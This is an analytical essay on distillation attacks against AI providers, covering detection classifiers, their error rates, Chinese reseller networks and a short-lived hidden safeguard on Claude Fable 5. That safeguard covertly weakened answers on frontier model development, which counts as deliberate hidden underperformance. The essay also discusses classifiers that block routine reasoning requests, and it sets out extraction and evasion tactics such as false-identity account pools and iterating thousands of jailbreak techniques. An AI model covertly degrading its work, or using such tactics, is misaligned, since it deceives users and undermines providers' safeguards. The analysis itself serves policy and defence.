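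The agencies behind the advisory probably had sources besides Anthropic's publications, perhaps including other AI companies or their own intelligence. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* notes that Anthropic had separately documented three of the six companies in February. Anthropic's September report added Alibaba and Zhipu, but not StepFun. The agencies also accuse Moonshot of taking a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, while Zhipu is the only lab that Anthropic describes targeting Fable. The advisory still isn't a fully independent check on the companies' earlier claims, because Anthropic passes its findings to the authorities.

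The same doubt applies when one AI company backs up another's accusation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have set up a way to coordinate against unauthorised distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, according to a Fudan University commentary on the dispute (2026). Sharing leads probably helps them catch campaigns that spread their traffic over several providers, but it also means that two companies may accuse the same lab based on the same evidence.

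### Replies from China

Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, covered the accusation in June. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the AI company SenseTime. Tian called the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and said the whole industry uses distillation. The Fudan commentary, published a month earlier, also complains that American labs describe a widely accepted technique as theft of intellectual property.

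Both are right that distillation is common, and Anthropic agrees. But neither point is relevant to whether Alibaba's operators opened 25,000 accounts under false identities, which would be the hardest part of the accusation to excuse. Tian isn't a neutral expert either, since Anthropic accused SenseTime in its September report of training on Claude conversations bought from data vendors. A better reply would be to demand the evidence, because Alibaba can't easily disprove a claim about accounts that only Anthropic can see.

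### The October defences

The claim that detection makes few mistakes is based on a new set of defences that Anthropic announced on 12 October 2026. The main one is a two-stage classifier that blocks attempts to extract Claude's reasoning. Anthropic had already explained the advantages of a two-stage design for another safeguard, which stops jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into giving harmful answers). In this design, a classifier that uses little compute screens every exchange and passes anything suspicious to a slower, more accurate one. The first classifier can be allowed many false alarms because each one leads to a second check rather than a refusal.

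As an invented example, suppose users send a million innocent requests and the lightweight classifier flags 5 percent of them. The accurate classifier then examines those 50,000 requests. If it gets 1 in 100 of them wrong, it blocks 500 innocent requests, a false-positive rate of 0.05 percent. Neither classifier alone has a rate nearly that low. However, a real attempt gets through if either stage misses it. Two stages that each catch 95 percent of attempts catch only about 90 percent together, if their misses are independent.

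By Anthropic's own assessment, the actual false-positive rate is below 0.1 percent and the system is roughly as robust as the one that keeps Claude from helping to make biological weapons, according to 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 推出新防护措施，模型蒸馏攻击窃取数据量最高降低 99%*. The company has also banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation. A false-positive rate below 0.1 percent is plausible for a two-stage design, but it can still mean many blocked requests on a service as large as Claude.

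Anthropic has made several different claims about the effect on distillers. In the one-line description of its post, it claims to have cut the rate of distillation by more than 90 percent. In the post itself, it cites "early evidence" that distillers harvest around 90 to 99 percent less data. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the narrowest claim, that the number of reasoning tokens distillers extract is "10 to 100 times lower than it was before".

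Anthropic probably measured the narrow version, which covers less than the others. A distiller who can no longer get Claude's reasoning can still train on its answers and on summaries of the reasoning. In the test 许 described, the model trained on summaries scored only about nine points lower than the one trained on full traces. OpenAI ran a similar experiment with cybersecurity benchmarks, and according to 新智元, the model trained on full traces generally did better there too. Losing 99 percent of the reasoning therefore makes distillation less valuable to a company, but by much less than 99 percent.

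杨's article also omits how Anthropic measured the 90 percent fall, which it could have done in at least two ways. It could have added up the reasoning that leaked to accounts it had identified as distillers. That total would fall if the defences worked, but also if distillers moved to accounts Anthropic hadn't identified. Or it could have compared Claude's answers with its hidden reasoning across all traffic and counted how often the answers reproduced the reasoning. Anthropic has both texts, so this is possible in principle, and it would also catch leaks to unknown distillers. The fall would be much stronger evidence if Anthropic used the second method.

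Even a real fall of 90 percent may leave a large campaign with enough exchanges for useful distillation. A tenth of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges is about 15 million, nearly as many as the three labs in the February disclosure made in total. This comparison is rough, because the October estimate counts tokens, not exchanges. Anthropic's research, described in the September report, found that distillation can bring significant gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns had collected. A fall of 99 percent, the top of Anthropic's range, would leave about 1.5 million exchanges and set the campaign back much more.

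OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, from 20 November 2026, describes a combination of model training, safeguards, detection and enforcement. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026) reports that in the company's internal tests, attempts to extract reasoning succeeded 54.0 percent of the time on average against GPT-6 Astra, released in September, and 0.2 percent against GPT-6.2 Astra. Six AI models carried out the attacks and could query the target only as a customer would.

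An advantage of this test is that OpenAI knew about every attack, so its count missed none. Its weakness is that it measures the average success rate, which is a poor guide to how much an attacker will get. Anthropic describes a lab that tried over 12,000 requests, each with a different technique, and then built a larger attack out of the few that worked. If 0.2 percent of 12,000 techniques succeed, the attacker has 24 to choose from. OpenAI may be able to find and block those 24, but until it does, the attacker can use the best one every time.

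### How providers try to avoid wrongful bans

Anthropic bases its case for the accuracy of its bans on its procedure. In the September report, it explains that it tries to trace suspicious reseller accounts to a particular organisation instead of banning them one at a time, and that it bans accounts when it is confident that their requests belong to a distillation campaign or other unauthorised use. This kind of investigation uses much more evidence than a single prompt, so Anthropic should rarely mistake a lone researcher for a company like Alibaba.

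Detection is less reliable for identifying who was behind each account, because resellers mix their customers' traffic. Some of the accounts Anthropic traced to Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Another account, which Anthropic found while investigating virus research, turned out to be a reseller's relay with more than a dozen unrelated customers. Resellers also use keys stolen from legitimate companies. If Anthropic shuts off a stolen key, the company loses access too, at least until it gets a new one, although it would presumably rather know about the theft.

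Identity checks should save many innocent users from bans where Anthropic applies them. When Anthropic sees signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, it can ask the user to verify their identity, and it bans the account if they fail to. An honest user who is flagged needs only one genuine ID, but someone running 5,000 false identities needs a convincing ID for each. Anthropic says its systems "can" require this check, but doesn't say that every suspected user gets one before a ban.

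## The view that the rules themselves cover ordinary research

Anthropic's low error figures concern false positives, but some researchers object that the rules themselves forbid their normal work. If they are right, a more accurate classifier will flag them more reliably.

Suppose a provider has 10,000 customers. Of these, 300 train some kind of model on its answers, and 10 of those 300 are building a rival product. If the provider forbids all such training, a perfect classifier will flag those 300 customers and no one else. The classifier's false-positive rate is zero and its precision is 100 percent, yet 290 of the customers it flags are no threat to the provider's business.

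### What the terms forbid

Anthropic's commercial terms, as ConductAtlas reproduces them, forbid customers from using the service "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models" without Anthropic's express approval. Customers also may not support anyone else's attempt to do this, which could cover publishing a dataset of Claude's answers that others then train on.

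Whether the rules cover a research project depends largely on what "competing" means. Claude is a general-purpose product, so almost any capable language model could replace it for some task. Chemists who use Claude's answers to train a small model that finds reaction temperatures in old papers probably aren't competing with Anthropic, but a university that trains a general chatbot and gives it away might be. Anthropic's *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* gives a broader version of the rule that, read literally, includes the chemists: customers own Claude's answers but need written permission to train or develop AI models with the service.

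Nathan Lambert, who helped build the Olmo models, describes a harder case in his newsletter, Interconnects. A lab uses a GPT model to produce some training examples for a small model that turns PDFs into clean text. It then runs the small model on a huge number of documents and trains a new language model from scratch on the results. Lambert asks whether the new language model is distilled from GPT, and the terms he describes don't settle it.

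Providers have mostly left such cases alone. American academics worried in 2022 and 2023 that they would lose access for training on API outputs, but Lambert knew of no action against a small model builder by February 2026. Large companies have broken the rule too. When OpenAI's lawyer asked Elon Musk in court whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology, Musk answered "Partly." Lambert thinks most start-ups and research groups with fewer resources than xAI have very likely distilled some from closed models as well. If so, a provider that enforced the rule strictly would find many customers in breach and would have to choose which to pursue.

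### Research that resembles copying

Several routine research tasks produce traffic much like that of the campaigns Anthropic has described:

| Task | What the provider receives | What it resembles |
|---|---|---|
| Generating synthetic data | Thousands of variations on a prompt, all about one skill | MiniMax's collection of coding examples |
| Grading answers with a model | Another model's answers, each with a scoring rubric | DeepSeek's use of Claude as a reward model |
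| Running a benchmark | One template filled with many different questions | The repetitive structure Anthropic looks for |
| Studying reasoning | Requests to write out each step before answering | DeepSeek's and Alibaba's extraction of reasoning |

Synthetic data means training examples that a model has written. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert calls it arguably researchers' most useful method for improving models day to day. Much of this work is dull, such as having a strong model clean up and refine existing text. A lab short of its own chips can also pay for a provider's model by usage instead of committing to a large computing cluster.

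Requests for reasoning are the clearest case of a rule that covers harmless work. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists common prompts that trigger its block on reasoning extraction, including a scratchpad for the model to fill in before it answers and a "reasoning" field in structured output. Developers have used both for years to get better answers or to check how a model reached them. Anthropic still allows requests for a short explanation or for the evidence behind a result, and offers a summary of the model's reasoning through a separate setting. That is enough for most applications, but less useful to someone who studies how models reason and needs the full text.

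For most of its other blocking categories, Anthropic warns in the same document that benign or beneficial work can also trigger a block. It gives no such warning for reasoning extraction, perhaps because the request itself is forbidden. If so, a student who asks for a scratchpad out of habit has made a prohibited request, whatever they meant to do with the answer.

### How much did DeepSeek take?

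Lambert wrote the February essay in response to Anthropic's accusations against DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. He thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were "only scratching the surface" as an experiment in training a language model. He expected them to have a negligible effect on the company's next major model, and guessed that a small team had collected them and that much of the training organisation didn't know.

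Assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, Lambert estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax together got 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to improve a model meaningfully. One training dataset for Olmo 3, a non-profit lab's model, contained 20 billion. On the same assumption, DeepSeek got less than 4 billion tokens, under a fifth of the size of that dataset.

An academic group could easily run a project the size of DeepSeek's, and a provider that looked only at volume and content would have trouble telling the two apart. DeepSeek differed in using coordinated accounts, which an academic group would normally have no reason to set up.

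Lambert described DeepSeek's use as small, but Anthropic later counted more than 12 million exchanges from DeepSeek in two weeks of July. Lambert's *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* puts the usual size of a dataset of example answers at around a million prompts. One prompt can lead to many exchanges when a model works through a long task, but even so, DeepSeek's use no longer looks like a small experiment.

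Lambert also claims, more broadly, that distillation has become less important to Chinese labs as they rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through its own attempts at a task. Another model's answers can't replace those attempts. Researchers have also found that training a model on a stronger model's answers sometimes makes it worse. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, agrees that people have oversold the effect of distillation, and doubts that losing access to American models would hamper Chinese labs massively. If Lambert and Beren are right, blocking distillation benefits providers less than the providers suggest, which weakens the case for flagging honest researchers. Lambert still thinks Anthropic's concern was fair.

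Lambert would judge abuse by how someone gets the data. He objects to jailbreaking the service to obtain hidden reasoning, hacking, and faking an identity, and he wants people to call these "jailbreaking or abuse" instead of distillation. This standard would protect a university that trains a chatbot on answers it paid for under its own name. It is harder to apply to Chinese labs. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, he has little sympathy for providers if banned labs pay for ordinary answers. But a banned lab can seldom buy from Anthropic without disguising who it is, which he elsewhere counts as part of the abuse.

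### The pattern as an answer

Anthropic answers that the pattern of traffic marks an attack, not any single prompt. A doctoral student who collects 200,000 worked solutions to geometry problems could match that pattern in volume, repetition and subject matter, but would not have hundreds of coordinated accounts under false names. The student might still break the terms, but the lack of coordinated accounts would distinguish the student from MiniMax. Anthropic's answer is therefore convincing for decisions that depend on coordination, such as banning a network of linked accounts.

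Researchers get some protection when providers look at the whole pattern of use, but that protection is much weaker when a classifier acts on one request at a time. The block on reasoning extraction responds to what a prompt asks for, so a developer using one account under a real name can trigger it with a prompt that includes a scratchpad. Providers have moved towards such blocks because they stop the data from leaving, whereas a ban comes after some of it has gone.

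### Claude Fable 5's hidden safeguard

The dispute over where legitimate use ends became much more intense on 9 June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the public version of a more restricted model, Mythos 5. Anthropic explained in its launch announcement that Fable 5 had extra classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which visibly passed flagged requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8.

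Anthropic described another safeguard only in the system card, a 319-page document about the model's safety. The safeguard limited Fable's help with developing frontier (the most advanced) language models. The examples were pretraining pipelines (the systems for a model's first, largest stage of training), infrastructure for training across many machines, and AI chip design. Ready drew attention to the passage in a blog post, and Willison (2026) quoted it at greater length.

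Anthropic would make Fable's own answer less effective, without the user seeing the safeguard, instead of handing the request to another model. According to the passage, it could do this by changing the prompt before the model read it, by using steering vectors (which push the model's internal activity in a chosen direction), or by applying a small set of extra trained weights. An engineer who asked for help with a training system could get a deliberately weakened answer from Fable, then spend days looking for the fault in the wrong place.

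Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations, which implies a heavy effect on those few. If they sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguard would have weakened roughly 30 percent of their requests. If they sent ten times the average, which is plausible for AI developers, it would still have weakened about 3 percent.

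Anthropic worried that Fable would speed up other developers, who might build equally risky systems with weaker safeguards, though it was unsure how severe this risk was (*System Card*, 2026). It also argued that its terms already forbade using Claude to develop competing models, and that without technical enforcement, the developers most willing to break this rule would gain an advantage. This is reasonable, since companies that respected the terms would go without the best model.

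### The objections and the reversal

The reaction was fast and mostly hostile. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, collected responses from several prominent people. Lambert called the hidden loss of access "appalling" and Anthropic "anti-science". Dean Ball, a former White House technology policy adviser, wrote of "secret sabotage" and thought it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the non-profit research group Fast.ai objected that Anthropic could still use its top model for frontier research while hindering everyone else, which would increase the imbalance of power.

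Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, joked about a model that becomes "a bit dumb" when someone asks about the AI side of Alzheimer's research. The joke probably overstates the reach of the hidden safeguard, since Anthropic aimed it at the methods and tools for training large language models. The visible biology classifier was more likely to affect medical researchers, because at launch it sent most requests about biology and chemistry to Opus.

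Anthropic gave way within about a day. On 10 June it announced that flagged requests about frontier model development would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as requests about cybersecurity and biology do. In the API, where Anthropic switches models only if the developer has set that up, it would refuse the request and give a reason.

Anthropic's explanation, which Willison reproduced, describes a trade-off that all detection systems face. When a safeguard is visible, people can reword a refused request until it passes, so the classifier has to cover many wordings and will catch more innocent requests. People can learn little from a hidden safeguard, so Anthropic said it could aim the hidden version more narrowly and release Fable quickly "with very few false positives". It then called the decision "the wrong tradeoff", and said users should be able to see what safeguards apply to them and why.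 A spokesperson warned Goldman that users might now see more false positives while the company refined its classifiers.

The argument about probing is sound, but "very few false positives" is hard to accept on trust when the safeguard is hidden. Anthropic could test the safeguard on requests it had labelled beforehand, but it could not count on complaints to reveal the mistakes those tests missed, because the people affected would think Fable was bad at the task. Each hidden mistake was also worse than a visible one, since a user who sees a notice can try another model. Independent testers relied on such notices too. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, Artificial Analysis found that Fable fell back to Opus on roughly 8 percent of the tasks in its main index, mostly science questions. Testers who use Claude Code can search its logs for answers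 from Opus and score them separately, but they would have had no such record of answers that Anthropic had secretly weakened.

The reversal addressed the secrecy but left the restriction in place. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, reports that Anthropic defended the restriction on national security grounds, saying, for example, that Claude should not help adversaries optimise their own chips. Anthropic also said the restriction leaves the vast majority of coding and machine-learning work unaffected. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop the whole category. The new mechanism is roughly the one Lambert had asked about on launch day, when he questioned why there was no classifier to downgrade AI research requests openly.

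### Helping to build a model and copying one

The hidden safeguard targeted people who wanted Fable's help building a frontier model, while the distillation classifier targeted people trying to extract Fable's abilities. These groups can differ, since an engineer who asks how to spread a training run over 10,000 chips may never train anything on the reply, and a distiller can collect a million answers about tax law without mentioning chips. Anthropic told users about the distillation classifier from the first day, and its current documentation still lists the two as separate categories.

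The episode shows that Anthropic was willing to act against users without telling them and to treat some ordinary engineering as forbidden. It is not evidence that Anthropic's distillation detection is inaccurate, or that Anthropic secretly weakened answers to suspected distillers. Anthropic has the same incentive to hide safeguards against distillation, though, because distillers also probe visible blocks. In February, it said it was developing ways to make Claude's outputs less useful for illicit distillation without making the service worse for legitimate customers. It did not say whether customers would be able to tell if their outputs had been changed in this way.

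Fable's biology classifier is the best evidence for the view that an accurate classifier can still block a profession's normal work. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* lists biology, distillation and frontier model development as the three categories with the company's lowest false-positive rates as of September 2026. On the same page, Anthropic warns that a large fraction of dual-use biology questions, including questions about drug design, may fall back to Opus, and advises against using Fable for professional biology research.

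Both statements can be true. Anthropic may count a blocked question from an honest drug designer as correct, because the question falls in the restricted category. Or it may calculate its error rate over all innocent traffic, of which biologists send only a small part. The same doubt applies to its figure of under 0.1 percent for blocks on reasoning extraction. If Anthropic counts the block on a student's scratchpad as correct, that figure doesn't include it.

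## Who uses gateways and resellers?

Whether providers flag the right people depends on who sends the traffic that looks suspicious. Ten thousand requests from one server in Singapore might come from a bank's programmers, students in Wuhan or a lab training a rival model. Providers mostly talk about the labs and critics about the programmers, but all three kinds of customer exist, and some of them share accounts.

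### Telling a gateway from a reseller

Commercial gateways that have agreements with the vendors are often called routers. One of them, OpenRouter, charges the vendors' standard rates, according to Qian's (2026) investigation for the newsletter ChinaTalk, *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a study led from the CISPA security research centre in Germany, provides the most careful test for telling such services from resellers. The test counts a service as unofficial only if the service gets round regional restrictions, sells access through its own credentials and does not disclose where it sends requests. This excludes OpenRouter, Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service and any gateway that people run with their own keys.

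| | Company gateway | Licensed router | Unauthorised reseller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose account reaches the provider | The company's | The router's or the customer's | The reseller's, often one of many |
| Where requests go | Staff can find out | The router publishes it | The reseller keeps it quiet |
| Who runs it | The employer | A registered company | Usually an unnamed individual |
| Typical price | The provider's | The provider's | 10 to 30 percent of the provider's |

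A provider can't tell most of this from a request, and the software behind an account doesn't reliably identify a reseller either. Willison (2026), summarising an investigation by Matt Lenhard, notes that most resellers run one-api or its offshoot new-api, free programs that spread requests over a pool of keys and also have legitimate uses. Zhang and colleagues found the same family of software behind 11 of the 17 unofficial services they identified. If a provider recognised new-api behind an account, the account could belong to a reseller or to a university's computing department.

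### The supply chain

The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* describes an office building in Beijing's Haidian district where, according to one occupant, six of the roughly 30 tenants sell access to Claude. A column based partly on that article, *중국의 토큰 그레이마켓...미국AI 정가 10%에 판매* (안, 2026), repeats its estimate that thousands to tens of thousands of resellers serve Chinese customers. The range is so wide that the estimate is close to a guess.

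According to Feldman, the sellers advertise openly on GitHub, the shopping site Taobao and Telegram, and take yuan through WeChat or Alipay. Some sell whole accounts, but a transfer station sells use of a model by the token. Chinese law forbids offering an AI service without registering it. Qian found that most transfer stations operate unregistered without being punished, but that the risk of punishment rises as they grow, which probably helps keep the market fragmented.

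Account merchants supply the resellers. According to 안, some merchants open accounts with email addresses and identity data left over from cryptocurrency or online retail businesses, and pay with cards topped up in a digital currency. Other specialists rent out foreign phone numbers for sign-up codes or get accounts through identity checks. Qian reports that some of those who handle identity checks recruit people in poorer countries to take them in person. Some programmers reverse-engineer Anthropic's software to learn how it detects resale. The reseller runs the server, collects the money and replaces accounts as Anthropic bans them.

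Almost no one runs the whole supply chain. Some customers are themselves resellers, who buy wholesale and sell to individuals on Taobao. A reseller may therefore not know how its accounts were created or who is using them. Even if it answered honestly, it might not be able to tell Anthropic who made a suspicious request.

### Prices

Sellers usually charge one yuan for a dollar's worth of Claude tokens, according to Qian. At about seven yuan to the dollar, that is 14 cents, a discount of 86 percent. Some charge as little as 5 cents.

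Resellers can charge low prices partly because their own costs are low. Anthropic gives new API accounts $5 of free credit, which a reseller can collect by opening accounts in bulk. At the usual price, that $5 credit sells for only five yuan, or about 70 cents, so this is profitable only if an account costs less than that to open. Paying for an identity check would easily wipe out the profit. Qian mentions that verified iris scans sold for under $30 in an earlier black market for the cryptocurrency project Worldcoin.

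Subscriptions are probably more profitable for resellers. Claude's Max plan costs $200 a month and allows far more use than $200 would buy by the token. If a plan allowed $2,000 worth of use (an invented figure), a reseller that divided it among its customers would take in about $280 and keep $80 after paying for the plan. Resellers also exploit company and student discounts and buy other people's unused quota. Some accounts are bought with stolen cards and cost the reseller almost nothing, but Qian could not establish how many.

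Willison also identifies companies' customer-support chatbots as a source of supply. If a shop's chatbot runs on Claude and answers any question, a reseller can send other people's programming questions through it. The shop owns the account and pays the bill. If Anthropic flagged the account for resale, it would be correct that the traffic was being resold, but the shop would not be the reseller.

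Some middlemen charge the official price or more, and presumably some customers pay it. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, tested 20 services that offered GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5, and ten of them charged at least the official price. The sample wasn't random, so that share is not an estimate for the whole market. Nearly all the services had to have an English interface and accept a card or PayPal, which leaves out much of the Chinese market. The researchers also didn't sort the services by whether a provider had approved them. They mention convenient payment as a motive for using such services, alongside lower prices and access from closed regions. A customer in Europe who wants one bill for several models may well choose one without asking whether it has the providers' permission.

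### Prompts as a second product

A reseller can also make money from its customers' prompts and the answers they receive, since both pass through its server in readable form and it can keep a copy. Records from coding tools are especially valuable for training because they contain a real engineering problem, the model's attempts to solve it and often a sign of which attempt worked, such as passing tests or the user keeping the code.

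By May 2026, when Qian's article was published, several Chinese developers had said that resellers used cheap tokens only to attract customers and made their real profit from the records. Qian considered it unverified whether resellers systematically collected and sold these records, but later wrote in the same article that the data "demonstrably enters downstream markets". The strongest evidence was several public datasets of Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning with no clear origin, which could equally have come from people who collected the answers themselves.

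In September, Anthropic gave more specific examples. It accused SenseTime of buying records of Claude conversations, which intermediaries had logged from their users and sold. It also accused MiniMax of running a resale service through a shell company with no visible link to MiniMax. The service offered models from Anthropic and OpenAI but no Chinese ones, not even MiniMax's own, and Anthropic concluded that MiniMax had set it up to harvest conversations. That is plausible, but a business selling hard-to-get American models would have little reason to stock Chinese ones anyway. 안, who helps MiniMax enter the Korean market and says so in the column, treats the September report as the proof that Qian lacked. The report is decent evidence that some resellers sell their records, but it doesn't show how common the practice is or that selling records pays for most of the discount.

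The trade in records means that ordinary use can also supply data for distillation. Suppose a student in Wuhan asks Claude to fix a sorting program, and a month later the reseller sells the conversation to a lab. The student wasn't trying to distill Claude and the prompt looked like any other, so a classifier would be correct to let it through, but the lab still gets its training data. The only way to stop this kind of copying is to cut off the reseller, which also cuts off the student.

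### Researchers as customers

Based on informal conversations, Qian describes the buyers as professors, students, tech workers, independent developers and hobbyists, along with companies that use resellers for internal work or build the access into their own products. Zhang and colleagues have firmer evidence about researchers, because researchers often publish their code, which contains the address to which they sent their requests.

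They began with the papers accepted in 2024 by two leading conferences, ICLR for machine learning and ACL for language technology. Of 4,183 papers, 2,113 had public code, and 92 of those used a language model through an API. In 21 of the 92, or 23 percent, the code pointed to at least one unofficial service. The team then searched GitHub for other projects containing the same addresses, checked those projects for more addresses, and repeated the search until they found no new ones. They ended with 17 services and 187 papers, of which 116 had passed peer review at a conference or journal.

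Most of the authors worked at institutions in places such as China where providers restrict access. Zhang and colleagues do not consider using these services misconduct, because official access can be unavailable or too expensive and few people knew the risks when most of the papers appeared. They did not name the papers and wrote to the authors privately.

The 23 percent figure is more informative than the 187 papers, which can't be turned into a rate because the team found most of them by following services it already knew about. The figure is still uncertain because it comes from only 92 projects, and it could be too low because careful programmers often keep a service's address in a private settings file. It also describes papers from 2024 and covers models from any company, not just Claude. Within those limits, it is strong evidence for part of the critics' case. A substantial minority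 of published researchers in this field sent their requests through the kind of service that providers try to shut down, and did so openly enough to leave the address in their code.

Anthropic has also found scientists in this market. In May 2026 it blocked a request for help with a grant application about making the chikungunya virus more transmissible. It traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists, with links to civilian and military institutions in countries where Anthropic doesn't sell Claude. The platform's developers used resellers for their own programming and complained that academic customers disliked having requests blocked. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It does not accuse the scientists in its case studies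 of intending harm.

Some reseller customers are neither scientists nor distillers. The operators of the fake dating apps in the same report got much of their access through Chinese resellers, and their invented personalities sent about 2.4 million messages in two weeks, or roughly 170,000 a day. That is more than five times the number of customer requests Moonshot forwarded to Claude each day. A reseller's account can therefore carry heavy, repetitive traffic unrelated to copying a model, although Anthropic had good reason to stop these operators too.

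### What the customer gets

A reseller's customer may not be getting the advertised model. Zhang and colleagues tested eight models at each of three popular services, using a fingerprinting method that sends a model prepared questions and compares its replies with those of known models. (Qian and 안 both report auditing all 17 services.) In 11 of the 24 tests, or 46 percent, the replies matched a different model from the one on sale. In another three, the model matched but its replies were unusually far from the official ones. When they tried the method on services they had set up themselves, it wrongly flagged one that was using the advertised model 3 percent of the time, so at most one of the 11 is likely to be a false alarm.

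In four of the 11 substitutions, the fingerprint matched a newer or stronger model than the customer had ordered. Others were downgrades. At two services, the model sold as GPT-5 resembled GLM-4-9B, a small model that anyone can download. Even when the fingerprint matched, the model could perform much worse than the official version. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the fingerprint test at all three services, but scored about 37 percent on a medical exam, compared with 84 percent for the official version. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the services used the real model but cut its reasoning short to save money.

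This matters even more to a distiller than to a student. A lab that paid for GPT-5's answers and unknowingly trained on GLM's would have wasted its money. A serious lab therefore has good reason to test its supplier, buy from one it trusts or, as Anthropic says MiniMax did, run its own accounts. The cheapest retail sellers probably serve relatively few large distillers, though nobody has checked.

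Wu and colleagues found fewer problems among the more expensive services when they compared each service's answers to factual questions with the official model's. Seven of the ten cheap services differed noticeably for at least one model, compared with two of the ten that charged the official price or more. With such small groups, a gap that large would arise by chance about 7 percent of the time, and Zhang and colleagues found no link between price and quality. When Wu and colleagues retested 35 combinations of service and model about two weeks later, seven had moved into or out of the suspicious group.

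They also found that five services reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API did for the same request. The services may have padded the count, or they may have added hidden text to the prompt, in which case the provider receives thousands of words that the customer never wrote. If that text asked for full reasoning, as Alibaba's fixed instruction did, an ordinary question about a spreadsheet could look to the provider like an extraction attempt.

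### One pool, many customers

Resellers often put very different customers on the same accounts. Software like new-api spreads incoming requests over whatever accounts are available, so a reseller would mix distillation with other requests even without meaning to hide it. Anthropic thinks the network with more than 20,000 accounts mixed them on purpose, to make detection harder, and it may be right. One customer may be responsible for very little of an account's traffic. Anthropic counted tens of thousands of messages within days from the relay account in its virus investigation, while the grant application that had drawn its attention took one customer about an hour.

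Take an invented reseller with 1,000 accounts and 5,000 customers. One customer is a lab, which sends 40 percent of the requests, and the others are students, programmers and small firms. If the software picks an account at random for each request, every account soon carries some of the lab's traffic. The provider finds the lab's prompts, traces them to the pool and bans all 1,000 accounts. Its precision now depends entirely on what one counts:

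| Unit | Hit by the ban | Belonging to the lab | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 1,000 | 1,000 carried its traffic | 100 percent |
| Requests | All | 40 percent | 40 percent |
| Customers | 5,000 | 1 | 0.02 percent |

The provider can truthfully report that every account it banned carried distillation traffic, even though 4,999 people who copied nothing lose their access, at least until the reseller finds new accounts. A ban can therefore involve few mistakes when counted by account and still affect mostly ordinary users.

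The reseller could make sorting easier by keeping each customer on one account, which would also save it money. Providers charge much less for text they have recently processed for the same account, and Qian notes that a reseller loses this discount when it moves customers between accounts. If the invented reseller kept its customers in place, only a few hundred of its 1,000 accounts would carry the lab's traffic. But a provider that can see that one reseller holds all the accounts will probably ban them all anyway, because its terms forbid resale.

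A classifier that judges single requests avoids part of the problem, because it could block the lab's prompts and leave the students' alone, whichever account they came through. However, Anthropic doesn't want to serve the students in China either, so it has little commercial reason to spare them. Customers in permitted countries who don't know that their supplier lacks permission have a stronger claim to be spared, and so does a shop whose support chatbot somebody has hijacked.

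Some people behind this traffic never chose to use Claude, like the Kimi customers whose requests Moonshot forwarded to it. Many of the conversations that Xiaomi replayed had reached Xiaomi through licensed routers popular in the United States and Europe. A developer in Chicago could therefore follow every rule, pick a Chinese model from a reputable router, and still have written prompts that Anthropic correctly classifies as part of a distillation campaign. Banning Xiaomi's accounts would not affect that developer, since the original conversation is over, but banning Moonshot's accounts might interrupt a Kimi customer's conversation in progress.

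### How much of the traffic is distillation?

Nobody has published figures on what share of reseller traffic is distillation. Anthropic's September figures for Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu add up to about 190 million exchanges between May and July 2026, but the company has not said how many other requests came through resellers in those months.

The missing number could be almost anything. Assume, for the sake of the calculation, that all 190 million exchanges went through resellers, and take two invented markets that both fit the estimate of thousands to tens of thousands of sellers:

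| | Smaller market | Larger market |
|---|---|---|
| Resellers | 3,000 | 10,000 |
| Ordinary customers per reseller | 20 | 100 |
| Requests per customer per day | 20 | 50 |
| Ordinary requests in 92 days | 110 million | 4.6 billion |
| Distillation as a share of all requests | 63 percent | 4 percent |

Neither market is implausible, so given the known figures, distillers could account for most of the traffic or very little of it. In either case, their true share would be higher if Anthropic missed some campaigns. It would be higher still if it included ordinary conversations that resellers later sold for training, which providers cannot count.

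The share of customers who are copying a model is much easier to guess. Anthropic has named seven Chinese labs. Even if a hundred smaller groups were doing the same, they would be a tiny minority in a market with thousands of sellers, each presumably with more than a handful of buyers. Most people who use resellers are therefore very probably not copying a model, as critics say, though the few who are may still account for a large part of the traffic, as providers say.

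Anthropic could narrow the present range of 4 to 63 percent considerably by randomly sampling requests from the accounts it has linked to reseller networks and reporting what fraction its classifiers identified as distillation. The result would miss the records sold later and would include the classifiers' errors.

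## Do capable abusers escape?

Anthropic says it has caught Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, and several of the country's leading AI labs. If detection suffers from adverse selection, the customers it catches should be the ones who hide badly, and few should be rich or skilled. These cases therefore count against the strongest version of the critics' claim. But they are weaker evidence than they seem, because several of the companies continued after Anthropic caught them, and some had made mistakes that a careful copier would avoid.

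### Networks that outlast bans

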